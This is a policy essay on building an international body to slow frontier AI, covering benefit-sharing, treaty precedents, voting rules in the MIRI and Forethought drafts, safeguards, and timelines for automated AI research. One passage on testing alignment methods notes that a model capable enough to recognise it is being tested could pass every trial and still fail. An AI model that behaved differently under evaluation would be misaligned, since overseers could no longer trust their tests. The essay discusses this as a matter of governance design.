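| 1.4 billion | $28 million | $933 million | $961 million | $0.69 |

The United States would receive $52 billion, or about $150 per American, in return for investing in the project. Countries seem to get their share of the reserve without investing, but Kenya's government is still unlikely to give up much for $1.20 a person. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya in 2024. Kenya has a little over 50 million people, so the reserve would take about 15 years to pay it that much, even if the project distributed $100 billion every year.

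The payments would also come late, if at all, while the state would have to accept the limits immediately. Suppose the first payment is eight years away, and the government discounts the future at 10% a year and gives the project a 50% chance of paying. The $61 million is then worth about $14 million today, or less than 30 cents a person.

The payment would have to reach $20 a person to be worth 1% of income in a country where people earn $2,000 a year. Under the same formula, the project would then need to distribute about $1.6 trillion a year. AGI might eventually produce profits on that scale, but frequent pauses would delay them and a halt would rule them out.

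A fixed payment from the day a state joins would be more persuasive than a share of later profits. In this example, the whole reserve is worth $10 billion a year, about 1.4% of the $725 billion that American technology companies set aside for AI in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. A levy on revenue from existing models would be a steadier source of funding than one on new data centres, since spending on those would probably fall during a halt.

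The body could also concentrate the money on low-income countries. About 700 million people live in them, so $10 billion would give each person around $14, more than 1% of their average income. Few of these countries make chips or plan large data centres, so paying them would do more for fairness than for enforcement. It may still be worthwhile, because an agreement that helps the poorest states is harder for others to dismiss as a cartel.

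Sums this small hardly matter to the states that could most easily undermine the agreement. The Netherlands would get about $40 million from the reserve if it were not a founder, while ASML alone sold about €28 billion of machines and services in 2024. Forethought would make most of the chip suppliers founders with their own shares, and suggests that governments could promise to buy very large numbers of chips. That works if the joint project keeps growing, but under a halt, orders would fall and the suppliers would want compensation.

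India would probably care most about chips. Forethought's draft treaty mentions the right to buy H100s or better only among the benefits of full members, so a state that isn't a full member could obey every rule and still be unable to buy them. Any state that accepts inspection should be able to buy chips for running models. This would give India something it wants now, and inspectors would know where the chips went.

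### Whether benefits have changed states' behaviour before

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA spends roughly €100 million a year on technical cooperation, such as training cancer specialists and breeding better crops. This aid has helped make inspection acceptable, but the evidence that it stopped any state from wanting a bomb is weak. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test (1974) in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

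A more reassuring 2017 study by Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because outsiders watched them closely and they had more to lose from sanctions. So a benefit can discourage cheating if a state depends on it and expects to lose it by cheating. The United Arab Emirates, for example, promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and in return gained access to the American technology it needed for its power reactors. But in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, even though it had tested bombs and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exceptions like this make the threat of exclusion less believable.

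The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which the economist Scott Barrett regards as the main reason participation held up. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

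The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid out more than $4 billion since 1991, mostly to convert particular factories, so governments could see what they were getting and when. An AI body could copy this by paying to move a university's chips to a monitored site and giving its researchers free remote access. But the protocol's biggest advantage was that companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals, and a country that wants its own frontier model has no harmless substitute to buy. Even with the fund, some factories in eastern China illegally made or used a banned chemical in the 2010s, and scientists found out only because they measured the air.

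The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offered states a share of a future industry by declaring the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies would have had to pay an international authority, accept production limits and sell their technology to the authority's own mining company. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. In 1994 a new agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory technology sales, and Britain and Germany then joined. The United States still did not ratify, and in April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

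By then the authority had not approved any commercial mining, so developing countries had received no royalties. They had made concessions elsewhere in the convention in exchange for a benefit that the industrial states later reduced. Forethought's equity reserve has the same weakness, because it promises a share of future profits from a technology that a few countries control.

States have also won better deals by withholding something other countries needed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with a framework for pandemic influenza. Vaccine makers that receive samples must sign contracts to reserve some of their output or offer other help in a pandemic, and industry contributes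 about $28 million a year.

Governments then tried to extend the idea to other diseases. The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, under which participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. But they left the sharing system to an annex and gave themselves until May 2026 to finish it. States cannot sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO.

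Poorer countries had good reason to insist on the details, because during Covid-19 they had waited for vaccines while richer countries bought far more than they needed. Non-leading states should expect the same difficulty with AI, so they have another reason to insist that limits and benefits take effect together, even if that means starting with a smaller package.

### Promises that leaders may stop keeping

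A state that gives up its AI ambitions needs to know that the benefits will continue after the leaders have what they want. OpenAI's history shows how such promises can weaken. It once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that the company planned to abandon this structure to attract investors, and it removed the cap in October 2025.

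Access is even easier to withdraw. In the summer of 2026, the US government pressed Anthropic and other American companies to curtail foreign access to their advanced models, according to The Business Times. Chinese officials were in early talks with Alibaba and other companies about similar restrictions. The restrictions came up in the same weeks that Xi Jinping was promising to share AI with the developing world.

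AGI would make the problem worse, because leaders who had it would need other countries' workers and markets much less, and possibly their chips too. No contract would help a small state much if the other side no longer depended on that state. This is a serious objection to Forethought's plan, in which most of the benefits come after the project succeeds.

Other states have more reason to join if benefits arrive early and in a form that providers can't take back. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for reactor fuel and assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. The fuel arrived, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Power lines, trained engineers and money in an independent trust would, like the fuel, be hard to take back once delivered. Non-leading states could also ask for data centres on their own territory that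 run existing models under inspection, so that a company abroad could not switch off a hospital's software.

A halt would make the promises easier to believe, because the leaders would stay about as dependent on other countries as they are now. It would also help if both the United States and China had to provide access, because a state cut off by one could turn to the other, unless the two agreed to exclude it.

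### Sharing without spreading the danger

The same resources that help a country adopt AI can help it break the limits. A gift of 1,000 H100s would let a government reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Strong models could help people plan cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a country that received the weights could remove the safeguards. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can make a race worse. A state that is far behind may not bother to compete, but if the gap narrows, it may decide it has a chance.

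Some benefits, such as internet cables and weather warnings, don't carry this risk. Money is fairly safe as long as inspectors can track chip sales. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving access to stronger models through the provider's servers, where the provider can refuse dangerous requests and limit how far users modify the model. Cloud companies could also watch for forbidden training on shared chips, and slow connections between the chips would make such training harder.

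But these controls conflict with what recipients need. A model on an American server is safer than copies held by each recipient state because the provider can cut off access, which also makes recipients dependent on the provider. The body could reduce this conflict by giving money, infrastructure and narrow tools permanently, while keeping the ability to withdraw strong models and large amounts of computing power. A state that lost access to these would keep its other benefits, but the loss would still be significant.

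### When an offer becomes a threat

A government may see little difference between a benefit for joining and a penalty for staying out. Dennis and colleagues describe how the leading states could exploit this by restricting technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offering to lift the restrictions for states that accept their terms. The leading states could call this benefit-sharing, even though the other states would get back only what they would have had anyway.

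An incentive to join can fairly be called a penalty if it leaves states that stay out worse off than they would have been without the agreement. Offering money or computing time that a state would never otherwise have received doesn't do this, but blocking chips that it could have bought last year does. The body can still defend blocking the chips, because they are the main means of breaking the limit and the danger would affect everyone. A ban on medical software would be harder to defend.

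Forethought's exclusion covers all AI-related trade, which goes much too far. If AI comes to help design and make most products, this could amount to a general embargo. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals and products connected with them. An AI agreement could similarly confine its restrictions to advanced chips, the machines that make them, and models above the limit. The body should also forbid suppliers from attaching conditions unrelated to the slowdown, such as using only one company's cloud services.

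Even narrow restrictions will cause resentment if the leading states exempt themselves. Dennis and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty improved security but created a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and those without, which has become more contentious over time. An AI agreement would start with a similar inequality, because some countries already have frontier models. The rules would be easier to accept if American and Chinese data centres were open to the same inspections as Brazilian ones. A state accused of breaking the rules should be able to see the evidence, reply, and regain any access it has lost once it complies.

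## Distributing votes and holding the body to account

States will obey an international body more readily if they accept its right to make rules for them. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) describes a common way to divide legitimacy into three parts, from Fritz Scharpf's and Vivien Schmidt's work on the European Union.

- Input legitimacy depends on who consented: whether the people bound by the rules, or governments that speak for them, had a part in making them.
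- Throughput legitimacy depends on how the body makes decisions: whether it works openly, consults others and answers for its mistakes.
- Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve the people affected.

A body can do well on one part and badly on another. If the United States and China privately agreed on a halt that prevented a disaster, the result would serve everyone, even though most of the world would have had no say. But the parts also affect each other. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) cites Schmidt's argument that a bad process can discredit both the consent and the results.

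Many scholars think the EU's results are its strongest claim to legitimacy. A slowdown body could not rely on its results in the same way. If it succeeds, no catastrophe happens, and nobody can prove that one would have happened without it. Its downsides, such as delayed medicines and lost profits, are much easier to see. The body therefore needs broad consent and a fair process more than most institutions do.

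Mark Bovens, a Dutch political scientist, gives a useful test of the process, which is whether somebody outside the body can get information about a decision, question the people who made it, and pass a judgement that has consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns this test into a grading scale. An arrangement fails if any of the three powers is missing, and the top grade also requires an independent judge.

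### Who sits on the governing council

The treaty draft published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes the body that looks most like a conventional UN agency. Its Article III sets up a conference that meets at least once a year and gives every party one vote. The conference adopts the budget and elects ten members of a fifteen-member executive council for two-year terms. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A technical secretariat under a director-general does the daily work.

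Those five states would have seats but no vetoes. The United States and China could oppose a change to the training limits and still lose by thirteen votes to two. If ten members attended, the minimum for a valid vote, six could pass the change. The draft acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law, and it may underestimate how much the great powers care about vetoes.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI, where the book's two authors also work, proposed a council of two members, the United States and China, instead of fifteen. The council can add members, but MIRI describes its membership as these two "initially and perhaps ultimately". MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals, which helps explain why the council is so small. The comparison is imperfect because the council's members would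 be guarding mainly against each other rather than an outside enemy.

| | Book's draft | MIRI's November 2025 draft | Forethought's plan | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council or board | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | 35 states, some chosen for their nuclear technology and the rest elected |
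| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Both must agree | Majority of votes, weighted by equity | Majority |
| Can the United States block one alone? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can amend the founding text | All parties, with no objections | The council alone | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of members, who must approve the change and then ratify it |

The small council saves the most time before the agreement starts, because two governments have to settle the terms instead of 190. It also makes amendments much easier, because under the later draft two governments can change the text for everyone. Under Article XIV of the earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party can block an amendment. If each of 190 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting an amendment, it would pass about 15% of the time.

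A council of two might not make daily decisions any faster than the fifteen-member council. The larger council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, so it could settle an urgent question in a day. A council of two has no way to break a tie, so if the director-general tightened the training limit in an emergency and either power objected, the old limit would return after thirty days.

Deadlock would slowly loosen the rules, because improving algorithms make the largest run allowed under an unchanged limit about three times as effective each year. Either founder could therefore weaken the slowdown by refusing to update the limit. Either could also leave the director-general's post empty, or protect a director the other no longer trusted, because the council appoints and recalls the director-general only by consensus.

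About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China and would have little representation. Their governments could join debates if the council invited them, suggest amendments that it need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. Only council members would fund the body's regular budget. The book's draft instead charges every party on a scale based on UN contributions and gives each a vote on how to spend the money.

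The IAEA's board falls between these two. IAEA (2025) reports that its members elected eleven states to the board in September 2025, including Togo, Peru and Saudi Arabia. The outgoing board also gives seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. This keeps the powerful states involved, but rewards them regardless of how they behave. According to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), the EU accepted in June 2026 that the IAEA's statute allowed Russia's seat, but called it unacceptable for Russia to hold one while violating another member's territory. An AI council with permanent seats for the two leading countries would invite the same complaint.

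The IAEA also shows how hard it is to add seats later. Its board has grown from 23 members to 35 (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*), but the last expansion took effect in 1973. Members approved another in 1999, but it has still not entered into force. Twelve member states cannot sit on the board because they belong to none of the agency's regional groups.

If the United States and China insist on starting alone, the founding text should set dates for adding elected members. It could let the two powers keep their vetoes but also require a majority of the elected members to approve loosening any limit. That would slow decisions to loosen limits, but those are the decisions where delay does the least harm.

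### How Forethought's votes add up

Forethought's joint project allocates votes by equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders hold 15% between them, and states in good standing share a reserve of 10%. Later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Companies can also invest, but only countries can vote.

An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States can win alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders together have 15, which is just enough.

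But suppose companies buy the whole 23%. If the project counts votes only on the equity that can vote, the American share becomes

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%.

This is more than two-thirds, so the United States could meet the voting requirement for a major decision on its own. The founders' agreement would be the only remaining check in the voting rules.

This result requires companies to buy nearly all of the 23%, because the American share of votes reaches two-thirds only if at least 22 points of equity carry no votes. It also requires the project to leave non-voting equity out of the total. If the threshold were two-thirds of all equity, the United States would still need 14.7 points from the other states.

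The third assumption is that the reserve for states in good standing carries votes. Forethought's draft says votes follow equity, but it gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and these states have invested nothing. Even India would get just under 1% of the equity from the reserve. If the reserve carries no votes, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

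| Who holds the 23% | US share if the reserve votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| States that can vote | 52% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The bottom row matters even if companies never invest, because the project sells the 23% in stages and nobody holds it at the start. If unsold equity has no votes, the United States would have at least 67.5% of the votes during the project's earliest major decisions, such as which company to hire and which values to train into the AI.

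Forethought's summary requires six of the nine founders (two-thirds) to agree, but its draft treaty text omits this. Under that text, the United States alone could meet the requirement for releasing model weights, cutting a country out of AI trade, or even amending the treaty. The omission may be an oversight, but negotiators copying the text would need to correct it.

Smaller founders might also lose their board seats. Forethought does not say how the eight would divide their 15%. If they split it in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would get about 0.2%. The Netherlands, which has the machines the project could least easily replace, would be very close to the 1% cut-off.

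The simplest correction is to write the founders' agreement into the treaty and give every founder a seat. Negotiators could also cap the American vote, as Intelsat eventually did. Either change would slow major decisions, because the United States would have to persuade at least five partners. Most of them depend on it for defence, so this check might be weaker than it looks.

### Objections to the body and possible replies

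The most obvious objection to these plans is that they exclude most of humanity. Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, complains in IPS Journal that, apart from member states' representatives, the only speakers at the Security Council's September meeting on AI were technology executives and one scientist, Yoshua Bengio. None of these speakers were women or came from civil society or poorer countries. Forethought concedes that its proposed founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

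Forethought replies that the likely alternative, in which the United States or its companies decide alone, is worse. Scher and colleagues add that a smaller council can respond faster, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country. These are good reasons for a small group to act first, but not for it to still hold all the votes ten years later, when the original emergency may have passed.

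Ramos also argues that businesses that profit from AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks, and that nobody has explained who would select the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei wants inside companies. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes a related criticism from the political right, predicting that the people who asked for a slowdown will staff the body and write rules that only existing companies can meet.

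Governments need people who understand the technology, many of whom work for AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand." But companies can advise a body without controlling it. The foundation that oversees MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, takes contributions from the wider community. *From TCP/IP to MCP* suggests that this may strengthen consent but that the foundation's limits on top-tier membership and board seats may weaken it. An international body should therefore take technical advice from companies but no money, and make inspectors wait a few years before working for a company they inspected, even though this wait would deter some good recruits.

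The worry about competitors is harder to answer. A halt would hurt the leading companies by stopping their next models, but it would also protect them from competitors who might have overtaken them. Governments could tax some of the resulting profit.

The Dossier objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that Americans should govern a powerful technology through their own institutions and that an agreement with China would in practice restrain only the United States. It cites the Paris climate agreement, which it says cost Americans dearly while China delayed. But under that agreement each country chose its own target, and nobody sent inspectors. An AI agreement could set the same limit for both countries and send inspectors to check compliance, though proving what a data centre is computing remains difficult.

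The United States would also give up less sovereignty than The Dossier warns. Under the November 2025 draft, it could veto every proposal and leave with a year's notice. Smaller states would give up far more. The two founders could amend the agreement, and the amendment would bind a smaller member such as Kenya even if it had opposed the change. If Kenya left in protest, it would have to surrender its large chip clusters and could still face military action if others believed it was building superintelligence. A fairer rule would let a state that rejects an amendment remain a member under the old text, unless the amendment tightens a safety limit.

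Some critics object to any bargain with an authoritarian government. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, partly because each member would demand protection from the others and few democratic leaders want to become dictators. A body run jointly with Beijing would let a government that does not answer to voters veto the rules for everyone else. Enforcement could also help any government control its own people, since officials would track chips and where researchers work.

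Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is more dangerous. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command it, with little public oversight. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't justify careless design, because a body can limit AI training without giving lists of scientists to every member's security services. Democracies have also made arms agreements with governments they distrusted, including the Soviet Union, because those governments had the weapons, and China is in the negotiation for a similar reason.

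### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Most safeguards that limit the body's power need not delay an urgent decision, provided the check comes afterwards.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | None at first, but a new kind of danger may require an amendment |
| Published decisions | Almost none if the reasons follow within days |
| Independent review | None if the decision stands during the review |
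| Protection of company secrets | Slower inspections, because experts must examine data on site |
| Term limits | Some months for each new director to learn the job, and longer if members cannot agree on a successor |
| Renewal dates | Months of negotiation each time |
| Rules for withdrawal | No delay to decisions, but states may hesitate to join if leaving is costly |
| Stated test for lifting the limits | More capable systems arrive later, which is the purpose |

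A narrow mandate would confine the body to large training runs, the chips needed for them, and research that could undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues explicitly allow work on drug discovery, climate models and other narrow uses, but they let the technical body change which research is forbidden, subject to the two founders' vetoes. An outside panel should review each extension, because an agency that can define its own powers will probably expand them.

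MIRI's draft makes too little of the technical body's work public. The body can give member states a summary of its tests on new models, but the details stay secret unless the director-general decides that releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Some secrecy is sensible, since a test might reveal how to make a weapon. But the body could withhold the dangerous details and still announce any change to a limit within a week, along with how each member voted and why.

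The draft is also weak on independent review, because the United States and China can each veto a verdict on their own conduct. With this veto, the draft fails Bovens's test even if the council has all the information it needs.

Ramos points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so the country under assessment cannot block the report alone. This works well with dozens of members, but in a council of two it would let each power rule against the other by itself. Until the council is larger, outside judges would be better. Each power could choose two judges, and those four could choose a fifth from another country. They could review a decision within thirty days, and it would stay in force in the meantime. A military strike, however, needs review before it happens whenever there is time.

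The rules on company secrets conflict. Inspectors may pass on to the council only what is relevant to the agreement, and they may not take data away from a training facility. But the American and Chinese governments see everything the technical body receives, so a company could reasonably fear that its methods would reach a foreign rival. The IAEA faces a smaller version of this problem and binds its staff to confidentiality, with criminal penalties for leaks. An AI body could add a rule that data collected for inspection must stay on site unless both sides' inspectors agree that it shows a possible violation.

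Both drafts give the director-general a four-year term, renewable once. Eight years is a long time in AI, but frequent changes would weaken the office in dealing with two powerful governments. A single six-year term might work better, because a director who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please either government. If the members cannot agree on a successor, the previous director's deputy should take over automatically.

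Annual reviews are worth the extra meetings because algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute limit. MIRI's draft has no expiry date and schedules a review every three years. At the current rate of algorithmic progress, a training run at an unchanged limit would by then be as effective as one 27 times larger today. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a review at least once a year, and over one year the factor would be three.

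An expiry date for the training limits would be dangerous, because each power could threaten to let them lapse unless it got what it wanted, and companies could prepare to race on the day they ended. It would be safer for only the voting rules to expire. Forethought's whole treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A slowdown body could require just new voting rules after five years. If members failed to agree on them, elected states could gain seats automatically, which would give the founders a reason to negotiate.

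*Article XV* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same withdrawal rules as the later draft. A state may leave if "extraordinary events", a phrase borrowed from earlier arms treaties, have endangered its supreme interests. A state that leaves must surrender its chips, which makes it harder to cheat by withdrawing but also weakens members' protection against a body that abuses its power. If a state left because the council had broken its own rules, the outside judges could let it keep chips for running existing models, under inspection.

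### When the limits should end

A body that can keep its limits forever needs a stated test for lifting them. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success at solving problems in AI alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. A 2025 public statement signed by tens of thousands of people asked for a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence.

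These are sensible aims, but they are too vague to settle a dispute, and none of the agreement's fifteen articles turns them into a rule. The United States and China could agree to lift the halt at any time, however little safety research had achieved. Either could also keep it in place indefinitely, perhaps to preserve its position relative to other countries.

In a more precise test, researchers would predict how a model will behave before each trial, and an independent team would then try to prove them wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that a method fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. That result would apply only to systems like those tested, so a method that passed every trial on today's models could still fail on one capable enough to recognize that it was being tested.

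The body should raise the limit in steps and repeat the trials after each one. If each step tripled the permitted training compute, going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take seven steps, or seven years at one step a year. The body could stop at any step, but it could not reliably withdraw a model whose weights had already spread. The limit should therefore rise only if an independent scientific panel confirms that each test has been passed and the council then votes for the increase. The council should publish its reasons.

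If the ban on research fails, better algorithms could triple the effective size of a permitted run every year without any vote. The panel would have to measure this progress and count it as one of the steps. Otherwise, when the body approves a threefold increase, the effective size could grow ninefold.

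## Building the body in time

A well-designed body would be of little use if it opened after AI systems had taken over the work of improving AI. Earlier institutions took between a few weeks and thirteen years to start real work, and the quickest had advantages an AI body would lack.

### How long earlier bodies took

The table counts from the first clear political commitment, and identifying that commitment is partly a matter of judgement. For example, diplomats had discussed a chemical weapons ban for years before the United States presented a draft in 1984.

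| Body | Political commitment | Time to agreed text | Time to entry into force | Time to first real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 | 35 months | 44 months | About 100 months (inspections) |
| OPCW | American draft treaty, April 1984 | 105 months | 156 months | 158 months (inspections) |
| CERN | UNESCO resolution, June 1950 | 37 months | 52 months | 86 months (first accelerator) |
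| Intelsat | US satellite law, August 1962 | 24 months | 24 months | 34 months (commercial service) |
| International Energy Agency | Washington conference, February 1974 | 9 months | 23 months | 9 months (members applied the text from signature) |
| UN weapons inspectors in Iraq | Security Council resolution, April 1991 | At once | Days | 6 weeks |
| Chemical weapons mission in Syria | US–Russian deal, September 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month | 17 days |

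Iraq and Syria received inspectors within weeks because they had little power to refuse. Iraq had just lost a war, and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes while its ally Russia pressed it to give up the weapons. The inspectors were also easy to find. Governments and the IAEA lent experts for Iraq, and the 17-day mission for Syria relied on trained staff from the OPCW, which had taken thirteen years to set up.

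The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates oil-importing countries' emergency reserves, is a better precedent for a voluntary body. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 had frightened its sixteen founders, and none of them had to bargain with a rival, because they all wanted cheaper and safer oil supplies. They put the agency inside an existing organisation, the OECD, which gave it offices and staff. They began applying the agreement the day they signed it, 14 months before their parliaments completed the formalities.

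Intelsat and CERN saved time with interim agreements. Comsat ordered Intelsat's first satellite five months before governments signed any agreement. The OPCW's preparatory staff trained inspectors while states were still ratifying, so inspections began about five weeks after the convention took effect. The IAEA took around five years to begin inspections after its statute took effect, partly because its members disagreed about how strict safeguards should be.

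None of the international bodies that were set up quickly had to inspect a great power. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which required such inspections, took nine years of intermittent talks. Setting up inspections under such treaties took much less time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, the United States created an inspection agency the following month, and both sides were inspecting by July 1988.

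A shock can speed up negotiations between rivals too. American, British and Soviet diplomats had talked about banning nuclear tests since 1958. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they finished a treaty in less than two weeks. But they managed this by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. An AI agreement could save time the same way only if governments could detect violations from a distance, which is possible for very large data centres but not for small ones.

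### When AI might automate AI research

The most influential recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal score, which combines many test results, has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. It also reports METR's estimate that the speed-up is 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the questions are. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 +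 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, which suit AI better than most real research does.

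The report strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company has reached this point, roughly, when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

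These forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, AI Futures Project reported little further change. Less than three months later, the group inferred a speed-up that had a probability of under 4% in even its most aggressive model. A model with such a large error over so short a period is weak support for any precise date, early or late.

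Others are more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the usual charts predict.

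Larger surveys give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, drawn from people with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2047. Both figures assume it arrives before 2100. A separate survey of 1,580 AI researchers, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), shows how much the date depends on the question asked. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give them an even chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2098.

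| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Just under 50% in 2027, and probably something close by the end of 2028 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, June 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
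| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could automate every occupation | 2098 |

Some of the 70-year spread comes from the definitions. AI could automate research at one company long before it could do every job in the economy, and a slowdown body would mainly need to exist before the first of these happens. But much of the disagreement is real. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the last 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to give the later dates less weight, though 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2047.

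Officials have started to take the early dates seriously. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that automated research could speed up AI considerably in 2027, according to Inc. Russia. The institute said it did not know when or by how much, and that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress.

A government cannot wait for this argument to end. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan should work if the critical events happen in 2027 and should not collapse if they don't. An international body therefore needs to be useful within months and still function decades later.

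### A timetable for an inspectorate

The estimates below start from a firm decision by the United States and China to limit AI. The first two rows use the IEA as the fast case and the IAEA as the slow one. The rest are rough guesses, informed by published plans.

| Step | Short estimate | Long estimate | Could it start before an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate limits and inspection rights | 9 months | 35 months | This is the agreement |
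| Bring the text into force | None, if it applies from signature | 9 months | No |
| Register all clusters above 100 chips | 3 months | 12 months | Yes, each government can search its own territory |
| Recruit and train the first inspectors | 3 months | 18 months | Yes, governments can lend staff |
| Make and vet seals, cameras and power meters | 6 months | 24 months | Yes, in joint trials |
| Move small clusters into monitored sites | 6 months | 24 months | Only in part, because owners need not cooperate |

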